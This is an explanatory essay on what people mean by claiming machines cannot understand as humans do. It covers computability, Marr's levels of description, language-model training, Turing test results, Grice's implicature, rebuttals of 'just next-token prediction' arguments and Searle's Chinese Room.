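# What people mean when they say machines cannot understand the way humans do

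## Background: computation, levels of description and language models

The claim that machines cannot understand the way humans do is one of the oldest and most common in the debate about artificial intelligence. Philosophers, mathematicians, AI researchers and institutions have all defended versions of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) quotes policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that describe AI language tools as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The explicit claim is that some step in human thinking cannot happen in a computer. People who make it usually also imply that creativity and general intelligence depend on that step. Both parts depend on facts about computers. Mathematicians settled some of these facts in the 1930s, but others are still open.

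### Turing machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing set out to prove that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether the statement is provable. He first needed an exact definition of "mechanical method", which he modelled on a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. His device, the Turing machine, has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next.

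The rules below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, add two whole numbers. A number *n* appears on the tape as *n* + 1 ones, so zero is a single 1. To add 3 and 4, the tape starts with four ones, a 0 and five ones, and the head starts on the leftmost 1.

| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not occur) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
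| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not occur) | write 0, move right, halt |

In state 1 the head erases the leftmost 1. In state 2 it moves right until it reaches the gap and writes a 1 there, which leaves an unbroken row of nine 1s. In state 3 it moves back to the left end, and in state 4 it erases another 1. Eight 1s remain, which is the code for 7. Nothing in the rules refers to numbers or addition; the people who use the machine supply that interpretation. Many arguments against machine understanding start from this fact.

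The adding machine can only add, but Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once someone writes that machine's rules on its tape. He coded states and symbols as strings of letters (state 3 becomes DAAA, and the symbol 1 becomes DC), so that a set of rules could be written as text. One region of the tape holds the coded rules, and another holds a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, head position and state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, adds a new entry showing the result of applying that rule, and repeats the process. Each step only involves finding, comparing, copying or erasing letters, and Turing showed how a simple machine can do each of these.

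An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine with a finite tape. The same laptop can therefore run a chess program and a tax program, and any general-purpose computer can run what any other can, given enough time and memory. Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the theory does not depend on what the machine is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century, would have worked with wheels and cards, so the use of electricity in both computers and nervous systems is only a superficial similarity. In arguments about machine understanding, "silicon" is shorthand for digital computers running programs.

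A function is computable if some Turing machine can work it out, given enough time and memory. This includes functions that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Many functions are still not computable. All programs can be put in a numbered list, but there are too many real numbers for any such list, so there are real numbers whose digits no program can print.

The best-known uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot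 exist.

### The Church–Turing thesis and the physical thesis

Turing's definition does its job only if it covers everything that a rule-following clerk can do. The assumption that it does is the Church–Turing thesis, which also bears the name of the American logician Alonzo Church, who proposed an equivalent definition independently in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions on the methods in question:

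- the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- without errors, it gives the result in a finite number of steps;
- a human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with paper and pencil alone;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every method of this kind. Turing argued for it from the clerk's limits. A clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares at a glance, and passes through only finitely many relevant states of mind. If this is right, a Turing machine can do the clerk's work. The logician Kurt Gödel otherwise admired the analysis but objected to the limit on states of mind, because he thought a mind keeps developing as it is used. Separate evidence for the thesis is that several very different-looking definitions of computability turned out to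 pick out exactly the same functions. Most computer scientists accept the thesis. Turing did not think anyone could prove it, and he described the status of a closely related statement as "something between a theorem and a definition".

The condition about insight matters most here because it limits the thesis to what people can do by rote. A person can accept the thesis in full and still believe that understanding involves some further, non-mechanical step.

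The claim that every physical process is computable is much stronger than the mathematical Church–Turing thesis, but both often go by that name. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) separates the mathematical thesis, which the original arguments support, from physical theses, the boldest of which covers anything a physical system can do. A careful version, named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Simulating a system here means running a program that reproduces its states or behaviour. The thesis includes the condition about accuracy because physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a Turing machine can handle only computable numbers.

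Physicists broadly suppose that a Turing machine could compute the future value of anything they can measure, according to *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless treats the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis as an open question. One reason is a 1981 proof by the mathematicians Pour-El and Richards that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether such starting conditions can occur in nature.

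The philosopher Jack Copeland coined the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the mistake of inferring, from the thesis about clerks, that mental processes are computable. The mistake is easy to make. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes how a contributor to a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science opened the printed volume and was astonished to find the fallacy in their own entry. The argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical depends on the physical thesis, and the original thesis does not support it.

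### Three levels of description

A computer that gives all the same answers as a person might still reach them in a different way. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr supplied the terms usually used to describe this difference. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) summarises his view that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure by which it represents and solves the problem. The implementational level is the material that carries out the procedure.

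Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the difference with sorting. To sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1, bubble sort passes along it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The first pass gives 2, 3, 1, 4; the second gives 2, 1, 3, 4; and the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves to get 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. The two methods produce the same result by different procedures, and either can run on a Mac or a Lenovo.

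| Comparison | Problem solved | Procedure | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort and merge sort, both on the Mac | same | different | same |
| Bubble sort on the Mac and on the Lenovo | same | same | different |
| Bubble sort on the Mac, merge sort on the Lenovo | same | different | different |

Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted lists, so an observer can't tell them apart by their output but can by timing them. For a thousand items, bubble sort may need almost 500,000 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. Psychologists similarly use reaction times and patterns of error to learn about procedures they cannot observe.

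"The way humans do" can refer to any of the three levels. It may mean that machines cannot produce the same results, that they produce them by a different procedure, or that they are made of the wrong material. The equivalence proofs of the 1930s concern only the results. They establish that Church's and Turing's formalisms compute the same functions, but Campero and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods the same.

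Philosophers also disagree about whether the middle level is a matter of fact. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that which procedure a physical system follows depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that the procedure is determined by the system's causes and effects, including what it would have done with other inputs. The sorting example favours their reply, at least in ordinary cases, because the two programs' running times diverge on longer lists however anyone describes the programs.

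### How a language model works in 2026

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. It works on tokens, short strings of characters. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and passes the vectors through many layers. In a step called attention, the vector for each token takes up information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came before it. At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

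In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that follows. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Developers don't write in any grammar, geography or arithmetic, so if the weights come to hold any, it is because it helped with prediction.

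After pretraining, a model can continue text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. Developers also train "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward can depend on whether the answer is right, even if the working looks little like anything a person has written. Lin emphasises that the later stages of training change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but these are no longer simply estimates of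 how a text from the training collection would continue.

The model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most products surround this loop with more software, which treats some outputs as commands, such as to search a database or run code, and adds the results to the text. Each action the model takes can therefore depend on the results of earlier ones. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetic databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Some products also store notes outside the model and add them back to the text later, which looks like learning from conversation even though the weights haven't changed.

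The claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" is accurate about the mechanism, as Lin grants, but misleading as a complete account. It describes the form of the output and the pretraining task, but not the procedure the model uses to make its predictions. Similarly, "it only puts numbers in order" describes both bubble sort and merge sort, which use different procedures. Engineers know the chips, the matrix multiplications and the training objective exactly. But Keller and Eisenmann point out that nobody can predict a model's abilities from these, or easily work out its procedures from its billions of weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given model predicts by shallow association or by something closer to reasoning.

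### The imitation game

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question of whether machines can think, then immediately set it aside. He wrote that settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would require something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

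Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, but may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, poses a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. To pass as human, a machine may have to hide strengths such as fast, accurate arithmetic.

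Turing allowed only digital computers in the game. Because they are universal, he could ask whether one particular computer, with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, could play satisfactorily. His question was about imaginable computers, not the machines of 1950. He also saw that the game might be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. The test therefore assesses performance, at Marr's computational level. People who think that understanding depends on the procedure or the material will not accept a pass as proof of it.

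Jones and Bergen ran a randomised, controlled, three-party version of the game with language models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play. *Who are you?* (2026) reports this figure and warns that such results depend heavily on the instructions. It also points out that the standard of five minutes and 70% correct identifications, which many people mistake for Turing's pass mark, comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

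Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's description more closely and set no time limit. The result was the opposite, with only one participant mistaking the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suspects that shorter limits produced the earlier successes. That may be so, but this experiment also apparently used GPT-4 rather than the newer GPT-4.5 tested in the other study. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

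## What is said outright, what is implied, and what follows from both

People usually ask whether machines understand because they want to know what machines will be able to do. The sentence "machines cannot understand the way humans do" states only a difference between people and machines, so listeners have to infer what that difference means for machines' abilities. It helps to separate the stated claim from the inferred one because they need different evidence.

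### Three statements taken apart

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes a New Yorker essay in which the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that ChatGPT "doesn't create, it imitates". His reasons were that the program has no persistent state, no model of its surroundings and no memory of past conversations, and that it produces every word by the same rules. He concluded that such programs are not an alien intelligence that people must learn to live with. Newport states outright that ChatGPT lacks these features, but only implies that a system needs them in order to create. His conclusion depends on both claims, because a program that could create without a persistent state might still be something people have to learn to live with.

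The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors made a related argument in 2021, in the paper that popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. They stated outright that the text these models produce does not rest on any intention to communicate or any model of the reader's mind. Their reason, quoted by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) in *Deflating Deflationism*, is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Bender and her co-authors also imply that nothing can use language with understanding unless it has learned by sharing thoughts with a listener. From both claims, they conclude that the understanding readers find in the text is an illusion.

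A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) states the dependence on human feeling and perception more openly, though only for some subjects in philosophy. It argues that beauty, value, obligation and virtue "all presume human feelings, sentiments and perceptions", which AI software lacks. It concludes with a rhetorical question about how such software could help a philosopher understand things it cannot feel, see, hear or care about.

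All three statements are about existing software, and none, read literally, rules out a future program that has what current ones lack. This matters most for Newport's list, because the software around many models now supplies some of the memory he found missing. A critic can reply that the models' weights stay fixed, but that complaint is narrower than the original.

### The argument in numbered steps

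The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people understand something, they carry out a certain information-processing step.
2. No digital computer can carry out that step, whatever program it runs.
3. Nothing can be creative or generally intelligent without carrying out that step.
4. Therefore, no digital computer will ever be creative or generally intelligent.

Premises 1 and 2 are the direct claim, premise 3 is the implied claim, and line 4 is the practical conclusion. The argument is also missing a step, which has yet to be identified.

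Anyone who accepts premises 2 and 3 must accept the conclusion, if both premises concern the same step. Suppose one researcher shows that computers cannot feel pain, and another shows that general intelligence requires a model of the world. Both could be right, and nothing would follow about whether computers can be generally intelligent. The conclusion also cannot be broader than the premises. If the evidence for premise 2 comes only from the language models of 2026, the conclusion covers only those models.

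### Implicature and the cancellation test

The British philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who is applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance and writes nothing else. The letter contains no criticism, but the reader assumes that the teacher is trying to be helpful and would have mentioned any talent for philosophy, and so concludes that the student has none.

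Suppose someone asks whether AI will ever do original science and is told that machines cannot understand the way humans do. That answer would be irrelevant if human understanding made no difference to science. The listener assumes the answer is relevant, and so adds the premise that original science needs human understanding.

By Grice's test, a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, but can't cancel what a sentence entails. "Smith murdered Jones, but Jones is alive" is a contradiction. "Machines cannot understand as we do, but they may still outdo us at everything" is surprising but consistent. So "machines cannot understand as we do" implies a limit on how well machines can perform, but doesn't state one.

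The test gives this result only if the speaker uses "understand" to mean something beyond performance. If the word means being able to explain things, make predictions and solve new problems, then a machine that outdid people at everything would also understand better than they do, and the sentence would contradict itself.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew the same distinction, without Grice's vocabulary, in an early 2024 talk called *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He said that whether AI will surpass people at all tasks is logically distinct from whether it will "truly think", so a person could answer yes to either question and no to the other. A commenter on his blog had insisted that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge. Aaronson replied that in that case it would not change civilisation either, but only seem to.

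Whether a claim is stated or implied also affects who has to prove it. People who only imply that creativity needs human understanding rarely give evidence for it. When a machine does something impressive, they can say they claimed only that machines don't understand the way humans do, which the achievement may not disprove, while their listeners go on believing that creativity needs human understanding.

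### Why neither claim entails the other

The sorting programs described earlier show that the direct claim does not entail the implied claim. Merge sort does not make bubble sort's repeated passes, but it still sorts the list, so a step can be essential to one procedure and unnecessary for the result. Similarly, computers might be unable to do something that people do when they understand, and still get equally good results in another way.

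The implied claim does not entail the direct claim either, because a step can be indispensable and still be well within a machine's abilities. Both sorting programs must compare items to sort them, and computers compare items easily.

The direct claim is about computation, physics and brains, while the implied claim is about what creativity and intelligence require, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A single creative or generally intelligent system that did not carry out the step would refute the implied claim.

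### Describing the step without mentioning machines

If the missing step is defined only as "whatever humans do that machines don't", premise 2 is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The phrase "real understanding, as opposed to simulation" has the same fault, but less obviously.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, discuss an openly circular version of the argument, which defines cognition as a human capacity. They accept that it is logically valid but call it "unproductively restrictive". They compare the case to animal research, where scientists found it useful to extend terms such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" beyond humans.

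If people define human understanding by contrast with machines, they also have to change the definition whenever machines improve. Aaronson complains that people treated chess as the height of human strategic insight until a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then moved on to Go, and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had bet $100 that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2026. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

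A better description names something people do that an observer could check, such as abandoning a general rule after one clear counterexample. Finding something an observer could check is harder than it looks. One of Penrose's examples of human insight is seeing that the axioms of set theory are consistent. Aaronson objects that he does not know how to measure performance on that task, any more than on tasting a strawberry, because a machine can always say it has done it.

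The description must also fit everyone who understands. Cappelen and Dever recommend checking each proposed requirement against the full range of human lives, and against any animals that use language. They apply this to a claim by Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller that acquiring a language relies on knowing what another human is attending to and guessing what they mean. Read strictly, the claim would rule out communication between dolphins. It may be true of how most people learn human languages, but that would not show that other kinds of language user are impossible. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views have such human-centred assumptions built in.

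There is no neutral way to decide how much human detail to include in a definition of a mental state. Grzankowski and colleagues use belief as an example. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a machine without feelings has no beliefs, but if belief only requires choosing behaviour to suit the circumstances, even a chess computer has them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the whole dispute over human-like abilities and shallow pattern matching to deep disagreements of this kind about language and cognition. A critic of machine understanding can choose a demanding definition of understanding, but must then use the same definition when arguing that creativity depends on understanding.

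### Four combinations

The two claims are independent, so a person can hold both, only one, or neither. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds both. The philosopher John Searle holds only the direct claim, while David Deutsch and the AI researcher Yann LeCun hold only the implied claim. Cappelen and Dever reject both.

| Direct claim | Implied claim | Who holds this view | What they expect of digital computers |
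|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Penrose | They will never match human mathematical insight, however fast they become |
| Yes | No | Searle | They could behave exactly like people who understand, without understanding anything |
| No | Yes | Deutsch, LeCun | They can become generally intelligent once researchers discover how to give them the missing step |
| No | No | Cappelen and Dever | They already have minds, which could soon be more powerful than ours |

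Penrose argues from Gödel's theorems that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no formal system can derive. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have also proposed that this ability depends on quantum processes inside neurons. His doubts therefore apply to computers, but might not apply to a device that used the same physics.

Searle fits his row only with a qualification. In his Chinese Room thought experiment he lets a program give perfect answers, so he does not claim that machines must fail at anything an observer can measure. He also allows the program to carry out any information-processing steps its designers like. He thinks the missing element is something that brains cause and programs do not, and "step" is a loose word for that. Campero and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the argument applies only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules or to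 every form of computation, including neural networks.

Deutsch and LeCun share a row but disagree about what is missing. Deutsch thinks it is the ability to create new explanations. He thinks a universal computer must be capable of this because it can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but that nobody yet understands the ability well enough to program it. LeCun's answer is closer to engineering. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a system that learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and plans accordingly. Both can say that today's language models lack something essential without doubting that machines will one day have it.

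Cappelen and Dever begin with what they regard as the simple observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They leave consciousness aside and do not claim that ChatGPT learns or uses language as people do.

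When someone objects that ChatGPT lacks some necessary feature, Cappelen and Dever reply either that the feature is unnecessary, which amounts to rejecting premise 3 for that feature, or that it is necessary and ChatGPT has it, which amounts to rejecting premise 2. Placing them in the bottom row therefore simplifies their position, which varies from feature to feature.

They often support the second reply by reversing the objection. In their example, there is already a good case that Smith murdered Jones by shooting him. A sceptic objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and that Smith owned none. If the sceptic has little evidence that Smith owned no gun, the reasonable conclusion is that he did own one. Similarly, if answering questions requires understanding, and ChatGPT clearly answers questions, then ChatGPT understands. The reversal is legitimate, but it depends on how secure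 the starting observation is. A ten-line program can print "Paris" when someone types a question about France. "Answering" must mean more than that if it is to imply knowledge and goals, and a critic can accept that ChatGPT prints the text but deny that it answers in this fuller sense.

### Grades of "cannot"

Premise 2 is that computers cannot carry out the step, and "cannot" covers claims of very different strength.

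| Grade | What it means | What could remove the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No program gives the right results, even with unlimited time and memory | A device that uses uncomputable physics, if there is any |
| Computable but too slow | A program exists, but no computer that anyone could build would finish in time | A faster method, a good approximation or a different kind of computer |
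| Not learnable from data | A suitable program exists, but training does not find it | Different data or training, or a program written by hand |
| Not realisable in this material | The step depends on a physical property that digital chips lack | Analogue chips or living tissue |
| Absent from today's models | Existing systems do not carry out the step | Further research |

A task can be computable and still take too long to be practical. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to check every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Someone who thinks understanding is computable but would take a computer too long must also explain how a brain does it in a moment.

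Whether a machine can learn to give correct answers is a separate question from whether it can compute them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take in 2,048 of them at once, so the number of possible inputs was finite, although it has more than 9,600 digits. A table listing an output for every input would also be finite, and any finite table is computable. One such table answers every mathematical question with a correct proof, whenever a short enough proof exists. But almost all the others produce nonsense, and nothing guarantees that training on human text will lead to the good one.

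Campero and colleagues offer a more systematic way to sort such objections, although they wrote about consciousness rather than understanding. They place 14 objections to conscious digital machines at Marr's three levels and grade each by its force. Degree 1 objections say that computation is not the whole explanation of consciousness, which leaves conscious computers possible. Degree 2 objections say that there are serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 objections say that conscious computers are impossible.

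Most of this carries over to understanding. Uncomputability is a degree 3 objection about results, and excessive slowness is a degree 2 one. The claim that the brain's analogue processing is essential is also degree 3, but it concerns the procedure. Even if correct, it rules out only digital machines; chips that work more like neurons might succeed. Timing is a degree 1 objection. The usual definition of a program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, so if real time matters to a mind, that definition leaves something out. Engineers can still build computers with the right timing. Some of the 14 objections do not transfer, such as the puzzle of whether a computer split into two identical halves would have one experience or two, which has no obvious bearing on what the computer can do.

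Campero and colleagues interpret complaints about today's models in two ways. A critic may infer from repeated failures that every computational approach will run into similar limits, which is an objection of degree 2. Or the critic may take the same failures as a reason to look for a better approach, which is not an argument against machines in general. LeCun's criticisms are of the second kind, so quoting them as support for a permanent barrier misrepresents him.

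The grades also help with the candidates that people propose in everyday arguments about what makes human thought special:

- **A soul.** This could set a permanent limit, but only if the soul contributes to thinking. If it provides only the feeling of being someone, a machine without one could still think as well as a person.
- **A brain that breaks the limits of computation**, for example by solving the halting problem. This belongs to the "not computable" grade, and it requires physics that nobody has found in the brain.
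- **A brain that is a quantum computer.** Quantum computers solve some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they compute no additional functions. The barrier would be one of speed, and it would fall once engineers built good enough quantum computers. If the brain's advantage is only quantum randomness, a computer can get that from a physical source.
- **A talent for going beyond past experience**, where machines only fill the gaps between their training examples. This concerns what systems can learn, and researchers can test it.

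### "Justa" arguments and how a critic can answer

Many statements about machine understanding leave out a step in the argument. Aaronson collected examples and named the habit "Justaism". GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator or "justa" stochastic parrot, and so the idea that AI could take over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy. He objects that people who argue this way go directly from describing the mechanism to a conclusion about what machines will do.

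Cappelen and Dever call it a plain fallacy to move from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil and is also a great work of art. Some sceptics add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded the point, and if it does not, the sceptic has assumed what they set out to prove. But a sceptic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour as producing correct text in response to questions, which assumes nothing about understanding either way, and then investigating whether shallow association is enough to explain it.

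Hussain and colleagues answer the claim that a system trained only to predict tokens can't think. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproduction. A simple goal in training can produce a complicated system. They also point out that several theories of the brain make prediction central to human thought.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends the analogy. A person working on a sum uses a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, but is not thinking about reproduction. The post describes research at the AI company Anthropic on how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will end. The model tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, which could not be inferred from the phrase "next-token predictor". The post grants that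 brains and AI systems use different algorithms, and that some of the differences may be important. The analogy shows that a simple training goal does not rule out thought, but not that training on text produces it.

Critics therefore have good replies, and the most direct is to name the missing capacity. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Searle, Bender and Koller from their criticism because all three name one. They also exempt experiments that find particular weaknesses in language models.

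Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a critic who appeals to the mechanism. The mechanical explanation must be incompatible with the explanation in terms of thought, and it must be the better of the two. "It only predicts the next token" usually fails the first condition, because predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself involve logical reasoning. It also tends to fail the second, because it fits anything a model might write and so can't be used to predict any particular output.

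Grzankowski and colleagues think the mechanical explanation does compete with a mental one in at least one case. When a language model reports having feelings, its training on human descriptions of feelings plausibly explains the report completely. A critic can use this against claims of machine consciousness, but the argument does not extend easily to reasoning, because models trained on examples of reasoning may have learned to reason.

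The hypothesis that a model relies on superficial patterns is more useful to critics because it predicts that the model's performance should collapse when someone changes the wording of a problem but not its logic. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given that answer even in versions where the mother died in the crash.

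Such failures count against understanding, but a critic has to rule out other causes. People make similar mistakes, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Models have also miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Cappelen and Dever go further and treat it as a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a model has no mind. They are right about isolated errors, since children have minds and make plenty of them. But consistent failure on reworded problems should lower confidence that the model has the general ability, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept.

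A critic can also argue, as Bender and her co-authors did, that understanding requires a history of communicating with others. The critic then has to show that this history is necessary and that language models have nothing equivalent, both of which are difficult. Developers now reward models for responses that human raters prefer, and Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to represent what people want through this training.

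## What the word "understand" can stand for

Someone who understands the sentence "the kettle has boiled dry" can explain how that happens and what more water would have changed. They can work out that the metal is now dangerously hot. They know which object in the kitchen the sentence is about. The sentence also feels meaningful to them, whereas a Finnish translation would not if they didn't know Finnish. In people these four things usually go together, so one word covers them all. A machine could have some without the others, in which case "does it understand?" has no single answer.

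### Four senses

| Sense | In the kettle example | What its absence would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge correctly under variation | Explaining the event, answering what-if questions, applying the same idea to a saucepan | Right answers to familiar questions and wrong ones when the details change |
| Having a world model | Keeping track of water, heat and metal, and using this to predict what happens next | Errors in long or unusual sequences of events, where no remembered phrase fits |
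| Having words tied to things | Connecting "kettle" with kettles through sight, touch or use | Failure to recognise or handle kettles, and gaps in facts that people rarely write down |
| Felt grasp of a meaning | The experience of the sentence making sense | Nothing an observer could measure, unless the feeling also does some work in thinking |

In the first sense, understanding is an ability that many different procedures could produce. A critic who says that machines lack it is predicting how they will perform, and a test can refute the prediction. Creativity and general intelligence surely require this ability, since nobody would call a system generally intelligent if it failed when a problem changed slightly. The implied claim that they require understanding is therefore easy to defend, but the direct claim that machines lack it fails as soon as a machine passes the tests.

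A world model is a better candidate for the missing step. Building, updating and consulting one are things a system does with information, and a critic can describe them without mentioning machines. Researchers can also look for such models inside networks.

The third sense concerns a relation between a system and its surroundings. Two computers could process identical signals, one from a camera pointed at a kettle and the other from a recording, and only the first would be in contact with the kettle. A digital computer with a camera can do the information processing needed to learn to recognise kettles.

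The felt grasp of a meaning is an experience, which might accompany a processing step or might make no difference to what anyone can do. Feeling that you understand something is also an unreliable sign that you understand it in the other senses of the word. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work.

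Many writers say that machines understand in one sense but not in another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but lack the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. The overview also argues that models don't reason as humans do because human thought develops through bodily interaction and shared social practices. This is a fair argument that models and people differ, but it doesn't identify any task at which the difference would make a model fail.

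### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that a machine could give all the right answers and understand nothing is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers only simulate thought, but that these simulations are useful for studying minds, as weather simulations are for studying the weather.

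His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's program could make the same inference by using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself in a locked room, where people give him three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. In time his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". The argument then runs as follows:

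1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, because the man in the room could follow any other program in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the wider target is functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its causal role, regardless of the material that plays that role.

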